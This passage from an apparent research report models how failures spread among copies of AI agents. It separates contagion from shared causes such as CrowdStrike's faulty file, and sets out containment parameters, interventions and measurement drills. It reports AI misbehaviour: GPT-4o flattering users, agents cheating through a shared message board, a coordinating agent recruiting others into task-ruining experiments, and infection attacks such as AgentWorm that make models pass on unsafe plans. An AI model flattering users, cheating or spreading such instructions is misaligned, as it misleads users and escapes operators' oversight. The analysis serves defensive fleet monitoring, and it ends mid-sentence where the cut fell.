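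These numbers are rough, and Halstead and Righetti regard them as order-of-magnitude estimates. A median of so few answers can shift when two or three people change their minds. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. They had also read the same draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

Respondents also judged two ways of reducing the risk. One was to keep models closed and have them refuse dangerous requests, and the other was to give vetted defenders access four months before an open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both measures to help, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

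The survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They did not think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. But they could not rule out that an open version would reach it.

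The estimates also don't cover worms like the Toronto team's prototype, which needs no elite exploit. It relies on known flaws and poor security, but it spreads slowly. Someone with an elite exploit could use it to spread a worm quickly among common machines and use a model to enter the rest. The survey had no question about that combination.

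## Failures that reach every copy without spreading

In a common-cause failure, one source sends something like a faulty update or a false news report directly to every copy. How fast the copies fail then depends on how fast the source delivers it.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers running Falcon a new configuration file that made them crash. It withdrew the file at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total.

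CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's detection rules, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for four months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read a value for it. When one of the July rules required a particular value there, the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The company's tests had missed the problem because they also accepted anything in that field, and the program that checked new files was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

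CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files had neither safeguard. When a faulty one went out, about 109,000 machines crashed per minute on average, whereas Code Red infected just over 2,000 per minute at its peak.

The 8.5 million affected machines got the file from CrowdStrike, not from one another. If they did so at a steady pace, withdrawing it after 39 minutes would still have left more than four million machines affected. A worm model could also fit the totals. Going from one machine to 8.5 million takes 23 doublings, so the doubling time would be 3.4 minutes, about the same as the Witty worm's. By that model, withdrawing the file after 39 minutes would have limited the damage to about 2,900 machines.

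A better model has no term for contact between machines:

dI/dt = u(t)(N − I)

N is the number of machines that would crash if they received the file, I is the number that have crashed, and u(t) is the rate at which the source reaches each remaining machine. If u is constant, I = N(1 − e^(−ut)), which rises fastest at the start. When the source stops, u falls to zero and no more machines crash, however many already have.

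Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a machine had to stay online long enough to download the corrected version. But part of the sensor loads early in Windows' startup, to catch malicious software that starts before other programs, so many machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Restarting sometimes worked, especially on a wired network, which connects sooner. Otherwise somebody had to delete the file by hand, and an encrypted disk could require a recovery key first.

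CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Both figures include sensors that never crashed, so the recovery rate among crashed machines was lower. New cases had stopped after 78 minutes, but repairing the crashed machines took days. An agent could get stuck in the same way if a faulty startup file made it fail before it could load a corrected one.

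### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Faulty weights are easier to replace when every copy runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

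OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update passed its automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small user trial. That trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because people often give agreeable answers good ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

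By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Exposure therefore rose for about a day, stayed high over the weekend and fell for about a day. OpenAI controlled this timing, and users did not have to repair anything themselves.

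The update raised the chance of a sycophantic answer in every conversation at once, but it did not make every copy fail every time, as the CrowdStrike file did.

### Three faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for three separate causes, which makes this case easier to analyse than GPT-4o's:

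| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions that kept the default setting |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Three models, one of them new |

Each change affected different sessions at different times, so the overall effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The same models worked normally for developers who used them through Anthropic's API, so the fault was in the software around the models, not in their weights. A chart of complaints alone might have suggested that the problem was spreading from user to user.

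The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff trying to reproduce it, who needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less had shown no harm in weeks of testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

### The same average and a very different worst case

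Suppose 100,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. An average of 100 fail per day, whether or not their failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10, and more than 150 copies fail on only about one day in a million. If the copies share every cause of failure, all 100,000 fail together on an average of one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The standard deviation is then about 3,160.

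The second fleet is more dangerous but would probably look safer at first. It has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, while the first fleet has about 100 failures a day. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is safe when all its copies fail for the same reasons.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, a 2022 study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, says that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, something that lets the cause affect several components. In these terms, CrowdStrike's missing value would be the cause, and the automatic delivery of one file to every sensor would be the coupling factor. Copies of an agent can be coupled through their weights, a system prompt, a tool or a news feed.

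Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures comes from a shared cause. Engineers call the fraction β, but it is b in the formulas below because β is also the infection rate in the worm models. If each copy fails with probability p, the shared cause strikes with probability bp and takes down every copy. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with probability (1 − b)p. The chance that two particular copies both fail is approximately:

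P(both) = bp + (1 − b)²p²

For 100,000 copies and p = 0.001, this gives:

| Shared fraction, b | Failures on a normal day | Chance per day that all copies fail | Chance per day that two particular copies both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

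If one copy checks another's work, a shared fraction of 1% makes it 11 times as likely that both fail. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because the term bp stays the same however many there are. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the model to three agents that vote on an answer, and adds that the number of agents makes no difference if the component that combines the votes fails.

Estimates of b for AI systems are scarce. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a value of about 0.46 for AI reviewers that run on models from seven vendors and each miss 10% of faults. This is the highest value consistent with the error rate and correlation used to derive it, so the true value could be lower. For electronics of diverse design, the expected range in the safety standard IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05.

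The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause hits every component, but the Claude Code bug hit only sessions that had been idle. The alpha-factor model, described in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), estimates how often exactly one component fails, how often exactly two fail together, and so on. That takes data on joint failures, which are usually scarce, and a fleet of 100,000 copies would need 100,000 such estimates. A method discussed in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* may be more practical for agents. It gives each group of components with something in common its own beta, so an operator could use one value for copies with the same weights and another for copies with the same system prompt.

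### How often different models make the same mistake

Mixing models from several companies may lower b less than an operator hopes, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

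Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

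Later studies have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models in its sample failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). That is about twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations, though 17 is a small number of problems.

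Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models. One wrong option may be especially tempting, or the official answer may be wrong, in which case every model that answers correctly appears to fail. Forecasting studies have a related problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If something unlikely happens, even good forecasters with nothing in common are wrong in the same direction, so these correlations overstate how alike the models are.

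Copies of one model are even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities. On three of its four question sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from two different models. An average of n answers whose errors have correlation ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, so ten copies of one model are worth about 1.1 and ten different models about 1.6. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4.

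Lower correlation does not always mean many fewer shared failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the chance that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are wrong together:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong at once 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time when their errors overlap as much as possible.

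Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that judged each claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

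Errors were common in this test, so two models would often have been wrong together by chance. When failures are rare, the first term of the formula is close to zero and the correlation matters more. If p is 0.001 for both models, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents about 28% of joint failures. Mixing models therefore helps more against rare failures than the test suggests, but most joint failures would still occur.

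Using models from different developers may not help at all against some triggers. Wang and Saxena showed models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a fake press release that had cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold their entire holding.

### Telling contagion from a shared cause

An operator who sees many copies fail has to decide whether to cut the links between them or withdraw something they share. The two patterns should leave different evidence:

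| Evidence | Contagion | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Onset times | New cases increase with the number of copies already affected | New cases follow the delivery of an update or message |
| Links between cases | Affected copies had more earlier contact with other cases than healthy copies did | Contact was equally common among healthy copies |
| Copies without contact | Rarely fail | Fail as often as the rest |
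| After the source is gone | Cases continue | New cases stop |

The times when copies started failing are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be misleading. If a company gives a faulty update to 1% of users on the first day, 4% on the second and 16% on the third, failures quadruple every day, as they might if copies were infecting one another. Investigators can check the failures against the release log. If only copies with the update failed, they can attribute the failures to the update rather than to spread between copies.

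Failures can also cluster by coincidence. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email, the US air traffic system, Chase bank and several Apple services all broke down. Officials ruled out a coordinated attack and described separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, though some experts found the explanations incomplete (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes a possible shared cause: AI tools were finding so many security flaws that companies rushed out patches, some of which broke their systems.

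In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, whose company runs the outage tracker Downdetector, considers the timing mostly a coincidence. The article reports that the tracker normally records slightly more than one large outage a week. If outages occur independently at a rate of 1.2 per week, about 3% of weeks will have four or more, which is once or twice a year. Four in one week are therefore weak evidence of a common cause. A better test of the patching theory would be to check whether the systems that failed had installed more of these patches than similar systems that kept working.

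To tell whether links between failed copies are evidence of spread, investigators also need to look at healthy copies, because in a busy fleet almost any copy that fails will have read something from another that failed earlier. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 copies read messages from an affected copy, and 200 of those 400 later fail. If 300 of the other 600 also fail, contact made no difference. If only 6 of them fail, contact raised the risk from 1% to 50%. The copies compared should also have similar tasks. OpenAI's agents with unsolvable tasks were more likely to search the shared service and had more reason to cheat, so contact and misbehaviour would have been somewhat correlated even if the messages had no influence.

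The most direct test for a shared cause is to start new copies with the same weights, instructions, tools and tasks but no access to anything the others have written. If a shared cause has made 10% of the fleet fail, the chance that 29 isolated copies all stay healthy is only 5%. If 1% has failed, getting that chance down to 5% takes about 300 copies. A few failures among the isolated copies would not rule out contagion, because behavior that spreads can also start independently in more than one place. OpenAI's agents, for example, invented a message board independently at least twice. The failure rate among isolated copies therefore matters more than whether any of them fails.

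Finding that a failure occurs mainly in one model or setting helps investigators locate the cause, but it does not rule out contagion, because an infection also depends on a weakness that the copies share. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures so often. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This led investigators to a training reward for that personality, which favoured answers with creature words.

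The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit of mentioning creatures grew almost as quickly in answers that didn't use that personality. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and it suspects a loop in which text written by models carries the habit from one round of training to the next. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

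## Which parameters decide how fast and how far a failure spreads

Contagion, unlike failure from a shared cause, depends on how often copies reach one another, how readily they adopt the failure and how long they keep it. The table compares the main cases. M marks entries measured or recorded directly, F marks those fitted to data or estimated from it, and A marks those that researchers assumed or built into an experiment. A dash means there is no usable figure.

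| Case | Population | Doubling time | What limited growth | Delay before detection or response | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 360,000 infected (M) | 23–26 minutes (F) | Fewer targets, clean-up, congestion (F) | – | Programmed stop (M) |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 infected (M) | 6.2–8.5 seconds (F) | Network bandwidth (F) | Up to an hour at many sites (M) | Lack of targets (F) |
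| Witty | About 12,000 infected (F) | 3–4 minutes (F) | Fewer targets (F) | – | Damage to its own hosts (F) |
| Conficker | 5–13 million infected (F) | – | – | – | Nearly a million still infected after six years (M) |
| WannaCry | 230,000 infected in 7–8 hours (F) | 1.2 hours (F) | Kill switch (M) | 7 hours (M) | Kill switch, for most copies (M) |
| OpenAI's message board | 1,200 agents (M) | 31 minutes for three hours, then much longer (M) | Few agents found the board (F) | 10.5 days (M) | OpenAI stopped the runs and blocked the board (M) |
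| OpenClaw projection | 40,000 agents (A) | 0.4–0.7 cycles (A) | Fewer targets (A) | 5% cleaned per cycle (A) | Nothing, it levelled off (A) |
| Assistants sharing files | 30 per group (A) | None, growth was linear (M) | Few infected files to read (M) | No defenders (A) | No healthy assistant left within reach (M) |
| Worm with its own AI model | 33 machines (A) | About 30 hours (M) | Probably computing power (F) | No defenders (A) | End of the seven-day test (A) |
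| CrowdStrike's faulty file | 8.5 million machines (F) | None, no contagion (M) | Withdrawal of the file (M) | 78 minutes (M) | Withdrawal, then repairs (M) |

The only doubling time for agents outside a laboratory comes from the first three hours of one message board, and there are few figures for how long defenders took to notice. A worked example can still show which parameters matter most.

### One outbreak, changed one number at a time

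Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an agent, all with the same weakness, and one of them fails. Each infected copy reaches c = 5 others per hour, and each of those adopts the failure with probability q = 0.4. Operators clean infected copies at a rate of γ = 0.05 per hour, so an infection lasts 20 hours on average. Cleaned copies can be infected again.

An infected copy then causes two new infections per hour, R0 is 40, and the doubling time is 21 minutes. The outbreak levels off at 97,500 infected copies and reaches half that number after 5.9 hours. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

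| Change | Doubling time | Time to half the final level | Final level | Infected after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 minutes | 5.9 hours | 97,500 | 2,400 |
| Half the contacts, or half the adoption probability | 44 minutes | 12.1 hours | 95,000 | 45 |
| Only half the copies susceptible | 44 minutes | 11.3 hours | 47,500 | 45 |
| Clean-up at 10% per hour | 22 minutes | 6.0 hours | 95,000 | 2,000 |
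| Infections last one hour on average | 42 minutes | 10.8 hours | 50,000 | 55 |
| 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 | 21 minutes | 4.7 hours | 9,750 | 2,000 |
| Ten failures at the start | 21 minutes | 4.7 hours | 97,500 | 19,500 |

A failure takes roughly ln(N/I₀)/r to reach half its final level, where r = cqs − γ is the early growth rate. This time grows only with the logarithm of the population size, so a fleet a tenth the size gets there little more than an hour sooner. The time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so halving the contact rate or the adoption probability roughly doubles it.

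Doubling the clean-up rate (γ) from 5% to 10% hardly helps, because removal is still far slower than the two new infections per hour. To stop the outbreak by clean-up alone, operators would have to shorten the average infection to less than half an hour. Close to that threshold, small improvements have large effects. At γ = 1.8 per hour, infections double every 3.5 hours and level off at 10,000. If γ rises by 10%, to 1.98 per hour, they take 35 hours to double and level off at 1,000.

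The delay before operators stop the spread matters most. If they stop it after two hours, about 50 copies are infected. After four hours, about 2,400 are infected, and after six hours, about 54,000. A more sensitive alarm gives operators only a fixed amount of extra time. An alarm that goes off at 100 infected copies instead of 1,000 gives them an extra 1.2 hours.

The same exponential growth makes forecasts sensitive to small errors in the contact rate. If each copy reaches 5.5 others per hour instead of five, the number infected after four hours is about 5,100, more than twice as many. An operator whose estimate of the contact rate is off by 10% can therefore be wrong by more than a factor of two about the size of an outbreak four hours ahead.

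### What mixing models can do

An operator can lower the susceptible share s by running several models. If a fleet uses n models in equal shares and only one has the weakness, s is 1/n. In the example, two models would cut R0 from 40 to 20 and five would cut it to 8. With five models, the doubling time would be two hours and the outbreak would level off at 17,500 copies instead of 97,500.

It would take more than 40 models to bring R0 below 1 through mixing alone. In general, R0 falls below 1 when s is smaller than γ/(cq), so faster clean-up reduces the number of models needed. If infections lasted two hours instead of 20, five models would be enough.

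This reasoning suits ordinary worms, since a flaw in one operating system is often absent from another. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) quotes an analysis of Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003, which concluded that a more diverse market would have left fewer systems susceptible. Language models differ less from one another than operating systems do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that models from different developers often have the same architecture, similar training methods and much of the same training data. A message that persuades one model may well persuade another.

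Suppose a failure passes between two different models with only a fraction α of the probability with which it passes between copies of the same model. With n models in equal shares:

R0 = (cq/γ) × [1 + (n − 1)α] / n

If α is 0.5, using five models lowers R0 in the example from 40 to 24, and adding more models cannot lower it below 20. Mixing models can stop this outbreak only if α is below 1/40.

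Wu and colleagues took unsafe plans from a modified Qwen model and tested whether models would carry them out. Qwen did so in 95% of scenarios and three models from other developers in 60% on average, which suggests an α of about 0.6. That would keep R0 above 25 in the example. The estimate is crude, because some models may resist unsafe plans from any source, including their own copies. Nobody has run the same test with plans written by the other models. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes on exam questions, which is another reason not to count on a small α.

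Mixing models can even make a fleet less safe. The attack in *AgentWorm* worked on all five models it tried, including one from Nvidia whose safety training was independent of the others'. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant, passed the infection on in 55% of trials, and the average over all five was 73%. If a fleet of Kimi agents replaced four fifths of them with the other four models, its R0 would rise by a third. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) also found that diversity did not necessarily make a whole simulated computer network safer, because the outcome depended on how vulnerable each variant was.

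Agents can also consult several sources instead of one. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), agents picked up preferences from the agents that evaluated their work. Replacing a single evaluator with a committee of three reduced this effect by 69% on average. The evaluators had almost identical preferences, so differences between them explain little of the reduction. The reduction is about what one would expect if each evaluator had a third of the influence. Averaging works for preferences and scores, but it would not protect an agent that reads three messages and obeys the harmful one.

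### Why most first cases may come to nothing

The equations treat the number of infected copies as continuous, which is misleading when there is only one. A branching process instead tracks each infected copy, which infects a random number of others, and each of those does the same. The outbreak ends if every chain of infection dies out.

In the example, operators have a 2.5% chance (1/R0) of cleaning the first copy and all its successors before the outbreak takes hold. Chance also affects the timing. After two hours, the average is about 50 infected copies, but nine out of ten surviving outbreaks have between 3 and 150. That range is equivalent to the outbreak starting up to an hour and a half late or half an hour early.

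Suppose instead that contacts are very uneven. Five percent of the copies post to channels where they reach 100 others per hour, and the rest reach nobody. The average is still five contacts per hour and R0 is still 40, but 95% of first cases infect no one. If the first case is one of the well-connected copies, it infects 40 others per hour, two of them well connected. After two hours, that outbreak has about 970 infected copies on average, compared with 50 when contacts are even. It later doubles every 21 minutes, the same as with even contacts, but stays an hour and a half ahead.

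Epidemiologists usually describe less extreme cases with a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. The chance x that an outbreak from one case dies out is the smallest solution of:

x = (1 + R(1 − x)/k)^(−k)

The simulated outbreaks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* provide values for R and k. With Kimi-K2.6, early cases infected 2.1 others on average and k was 0.37, which gives the outbreak a 68% chance of dying out. If all the assistants had been equally infectious, the chance would have been 17%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, early cases infected only 1.3 others on average, but the infections were spread more evenly across cases, and the chance of dying out is 56%. An outbreak with a higher R can therefore be more likely to die out early. The values of R and k are rough, so these chances are too.

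With Kimi's parameter values, there is only a 2% chance that ten independent first cases would all die out. Even so, one case may cause most of the infections. In 10 of the 12 simulated outbreaks, more than half of all infections descended from one of the three original files.

A series of failures that did not spread gives an operator only weak evidence of safety. If 95% of first cases cause no large outbreak and a new first case arises every day, a large outbreak will start about every 20 days.

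### When busy agents infect busy agents

In the uneven fleet, well-connected copies were no more likely than others to catch the failure. But coordinating agents often talk mainly to other coordinating agents. If 10% of the copies that a well-connected copy reaches are also well connected, instead of 5%, R0 doubles to 80 and the doubling time falls to about 11 minutes, even though the average number of contacts stays the same.

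This clustering can also sustain an outbreak that would otherwise fade. Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel (2025), in *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading*, measure it with a correlation, θ, between how infectious a case is and how infectious the case that caused it was. When the average case infects R others and R is below 1, an outbreak can still persist if θ exceeds:

θ* = (1 − R) / (1 − R + 1/k)

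The correlation threshold is 0.09 for R = 0.9 and k = 1, and falls to 0.04 with Kimi's k of 0.37. Clustering can make rare outbreaks much larger even below the threshold. In simulations with R = 0.9 and k = 1, a correlation of 0.08 increased the size of a one-in-a-hundred outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000.

Silva de Leonardi and Dalziel estimated θ from 47 records of who infected whom, covering 13 human diseases, and found a median of 0.13. They warn that the sample is not representative. No such estimates exist for agents, but an operator who has brought the average below 1 should still check whether the remaining infections are concentrated among coordinators.

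### Networks with hubs

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied an extreme form of uneven contact. Reports on 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed that many survived for months at very low levels, although antivirus software could usually remove them within days or weeks of the first report. In the standard SIS model, an infection can persist at such low levels only if its infection rate is barely above the threshold, which is unlikely to be true of so many viruses.

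Their explanation was that email links people very unevenly. In a scale-free network, most members have a few links and a small number, the hubs, have a great many. A hub catches an infection easily because it has so many neighbours, and passes it on to just as many. Let τ be the infection rate per link divided by the removal rate. If everybody has six links, the infection dies out when τ is below about 1/6. In an infinitely large scale-free network with the same average, there is no threshold at all, and the share of infected members settles at approximately:

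2e^(−1/(3τ))

At τ = 0.1, which is too low for an outbreak in the even network, about 7% stay infected, and at τ = 0.05 about 0.25% do. Hubs therefore let weak infections survive, but mostly at low levels.

Real networks are finite, which brings the threshold back, a point *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits to May and Lloyd. The threshold is roughly the average number of links per agent divided by the average of the squared number of links. For a scale-free network of 100,000 agents with six links on average, that is about 0.06, roughly a third of the value for an even network. An infection with τ = 0.05 would die out in that network, while one with τ = 0.1 would persist. How uneven the network is also matters. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, networks in which very large hubs are rare enough behave like even ones.

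The links in these models run both ways, but links between agents often run only one way. An agent that posts to thousands of readers but reads almost nothing is unlikely to catch a failure from them, and an agent that only reads can catch a failure but not pass it on. The most dangerous hub both receives from and sends to many agents, such as a coordinator that reads reports from hundreds of agents and sends them new tasks. OpenAI's July message board had such a coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

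### Adaptation, shared files and new first cases

The equations assume that c and q stay constant, but agents can change both. OpenAI's agents did so by sharing better methods and by recruiting. The coordinator assigned agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. A value of q measured on the first day may therefore be too low by the third.

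Agents can also divide up their targets so that no two contact the same one. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* cites a 2004 simulation by Staniford and colleagues that applied this idea to a worm like Slammer. The simulated worm started with a complete list of vulnerable machines and a plan for which machines would infect which others, and it reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Most of the gain in speed came from not having to search, since only about one random address in 57,000 led Slammer to a vulnerable machine.

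Agents that already know one another's addresses would gain less from coordinating their contacts. In the worked example, early contacts rarely overlap even without coordination, so coordination would mainly shorten the end of the outbreak. With random contacts, the number of infected copies takes 3.5 hours to rise from half its final level to 99.9% of it. Perfectly coordinated copies could infect all the rest in about one doubling time, 21 minutes.

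Leaving out shared files and message boards is a different kind of omission, because they can infect agents after every infected agent has gone. In one of the *Share-Borne AI Virus* outbreaks, the infections descended from one file stopped for 23 time steps, and then five more occurred. An operator who watched only the agents would have thought that line of infection had died out. When files can reinfect agents, the removal rate has to include the time it takes to clean them.

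If agents can also go wrong by themselves, new first cases will keep appearing. Below the threshold of R0 = 1, each first case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R0) cases, counting itself. That is two cases at R0 = 0.5 and ten at R0 = 0.9. A fleet with five spontaneous failures per day and an R0 of 0.9 would therefore have about 50 cases per day without a self-sustaining outbreak. Preventing first cases and reducing spread both lower that total, but above the threshold a single missed case can start a self-sustaining outbreak.

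### Measuring the parameters in a working fleet

Wu and colleagues write that measuring contact rates, recovery rates and R0 requires fully logged experiments on groups of agents. No published source gives reliable values of these for deployed agents.

Operators could measure contact even when no session is infected, by logging each time one session reads something that another wrote, including files and tool outputs. The average number of different sessions that read a session's output per hour is c, and the variation between sessions indicates how much superspreading to expect. Operators could also use the log to find which agents both read and write a lot, and whether those agents mostly contact one another.

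To measure adoption, researchers have to expose agents to something that can spread. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical method in which an infected agent talks to a fixed number of healthy agents in separate conversations, and an AI judge checks the messages and files of each exposed agent for signs of infection. The test then continues from one hop to the next with the same number of conversations, whereas following every infected agent would soon require too many. The method also shows whether the failure becomes less infectious as agents pass it on. An operator could run the test with a harmless instruction, such as adding a certain word to every report. About 370 exposures are enough to estimate a q near 0.4 to within five percentage points.

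Exposing the same agents repeatedly would also distinguish a low q from a low s, because the number of adopters levels off early only if the remaining agents lack the weakness.

An operator can measure the removal rate with an unannounced drill. The operator plants a harmless but visible fault in a few copies and records how long staff take to notice it, stop the copies and clean any files the copies wrote. Restarting the copies afterwards would show whether the fault returns. Recording the time to notice separately from the time to clean is useful because an infection grows unchecked until someone notices it.

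The rate of spontaneous failures is the hardest to measure, because rare failures show up only over a very large number of ordinary tasks. Contact and removal seem the best parameters to measure first, because they may vary far more than q. Laboratory values of q mostly lie between 0.4 and 1, a factor of 2.5, but an agent may have two readers or two thousand, and an infection may last minutes or weeks.

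## Which interventions slowed worms and which would work on agents

Defenders have tried to change every parameter of a worm's spread, with very uneven results. The table lists the main interventions and the best evidence for each. "Outbreak" means people used the intervention in a real outbreak, whether or not it worked.

| Intervention | Parameter | Evidence from worms | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
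| Filters and separate networks | Contact rate | Outbreaks (late or partial), simulations | Laboratory tests |
| Limits on new contacts | Contact rate | Test on 16 machines | None |
| Default firewall, automatic updates | Susceptible share | Outbreaks, with rival explanations | None |
| Safer instructions, a second model as reviewer | Adoption probability | No counterpart | Laboratory tests |
| Counter-worm | Removal rate | Outbreak, with heavy damage | None |
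| Restart or wipe that leaves the weakness | Removal rate | Outbreaks, failed | Outbreak, failed |
| Stopping every run and blocking shared files | Removal rate, contact rate | No counterpart | Outbreak, worked once |
| Staged release and rollback | Susceptible share | None | Incidents without contagion |

### How fast a filter has to act

A filter blocks an infected machine's packets before they reach a healthy machine, so it lowers the contact rate without repairing either machine. Operators filtered Slammer's traffic, but only after the worm had infected nearly everything it could. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to test how fast a filter would have to react. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second from each infected machine.

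One study compared two strategies for containing a worm. With blacklisting, uninfected machines ignore all packets from addresses known to be infected. With content filtering, they discard any packet that contains a known piece of the worm's code. To keep infections below 1% for 24 hours, blacklisting had to block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began, because one recognised sample is enough to block every copy of the worm.

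The 20-minute limit follows from the basic model. One random probe in 11,900 reaches a vulnerable machine, so at ten probes per second an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find one. If defenders block the infected machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R0 is below 1.

Moore and colleagues write that any longer delay would eventually let the worm infect every vulnerable machine. That is too pessimistic, because each machine still has only a limited time in which to infect others. In the SIR model, the share z that ever becomes infected is the solution of:

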